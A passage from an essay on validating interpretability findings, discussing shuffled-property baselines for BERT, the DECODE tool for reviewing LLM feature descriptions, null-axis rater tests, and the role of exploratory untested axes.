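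A comparison with chance needs numbers, because a verbal summary can also reflect its author's expectations. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) predicted lists of human-described properties, such as what an object looks like, from BERT's input vectors. They then repeated the test after shuffling the properties to make them meaningless. They write that the shuffled properties did nearly as well as the real ones, but in their results, accuracy on one dataset was 0.25 for the real properties and 0.10 for the shuffled ones. On another dataset, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.30.

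Their warning still has a basis. Under their scoring method, even a property list used to predict itself scored only 0.27 on the first dataset, or 0.13 after shuffling. The real list reached 93 percent of its limit, and the shuffled list reached 77 percent of its own. Abdelhalim and colleagues also found that replacing an object's true categories with random ones lowered accuracy only from 0.25 to 0.23.

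The order in which a tool presents information also matters. *DECODE* (2026) describes a tool for checking the descriptions that language models write for features. One participant read the suggested descriptions before the examples, and the suggestions anchored their interpretation. Another read the examples first, couldn't find a concept, and adopted the suggestion "careful examination of records". This participant then returned to the examples, found several mismatches, and marked the description "Need Revision". These are only two individual cases, but they suggest that a tool should show the words before any suggested label and make the label easy to reject.

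Plisiecki proposes a related check. People name a direction from its nearest words without knowing its label, and the researcher measures whether they agree. People also find patterns in random directions, so some of the word lists should come from null axes. A researcher could show each rater five unlabelled lists, one from the real axis and the rest from null axes, and ask which one runs from safe to dangerous. A rater who guesses has a 20 percent chance of choosing the real axis, and three who guess independently have a 0.8 percent chance of all choosing it.

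### Exploring with untested axes

Requiring all these tests before anyone looks at an axis would make exploration very slow. An untested axis takes seconds to build and can point readers to words they would never have thought to compare. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements because the purpose of that work is to produce hypotheses, not test them. A false lead does little harm if someone checks it before relying on it.

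An and colleagues compared political forums and found that *immigration* had a surprisingly positive score among Trump supporters. The most obvious interpretation of this score was wrong, but the score was useful because it led them to the right comments.

Users tend to investigate surprising results and accept expected ones, so errors that agree with the hypothesis are more likely to go unnoticed. Reading a few of the texts behind expected scores too would catch some of these errors. A hypothesis suggested by an exploratory ranking can't be tested on the same words that suggested it. The user needs new words or texts, chosen before seeing how they score.
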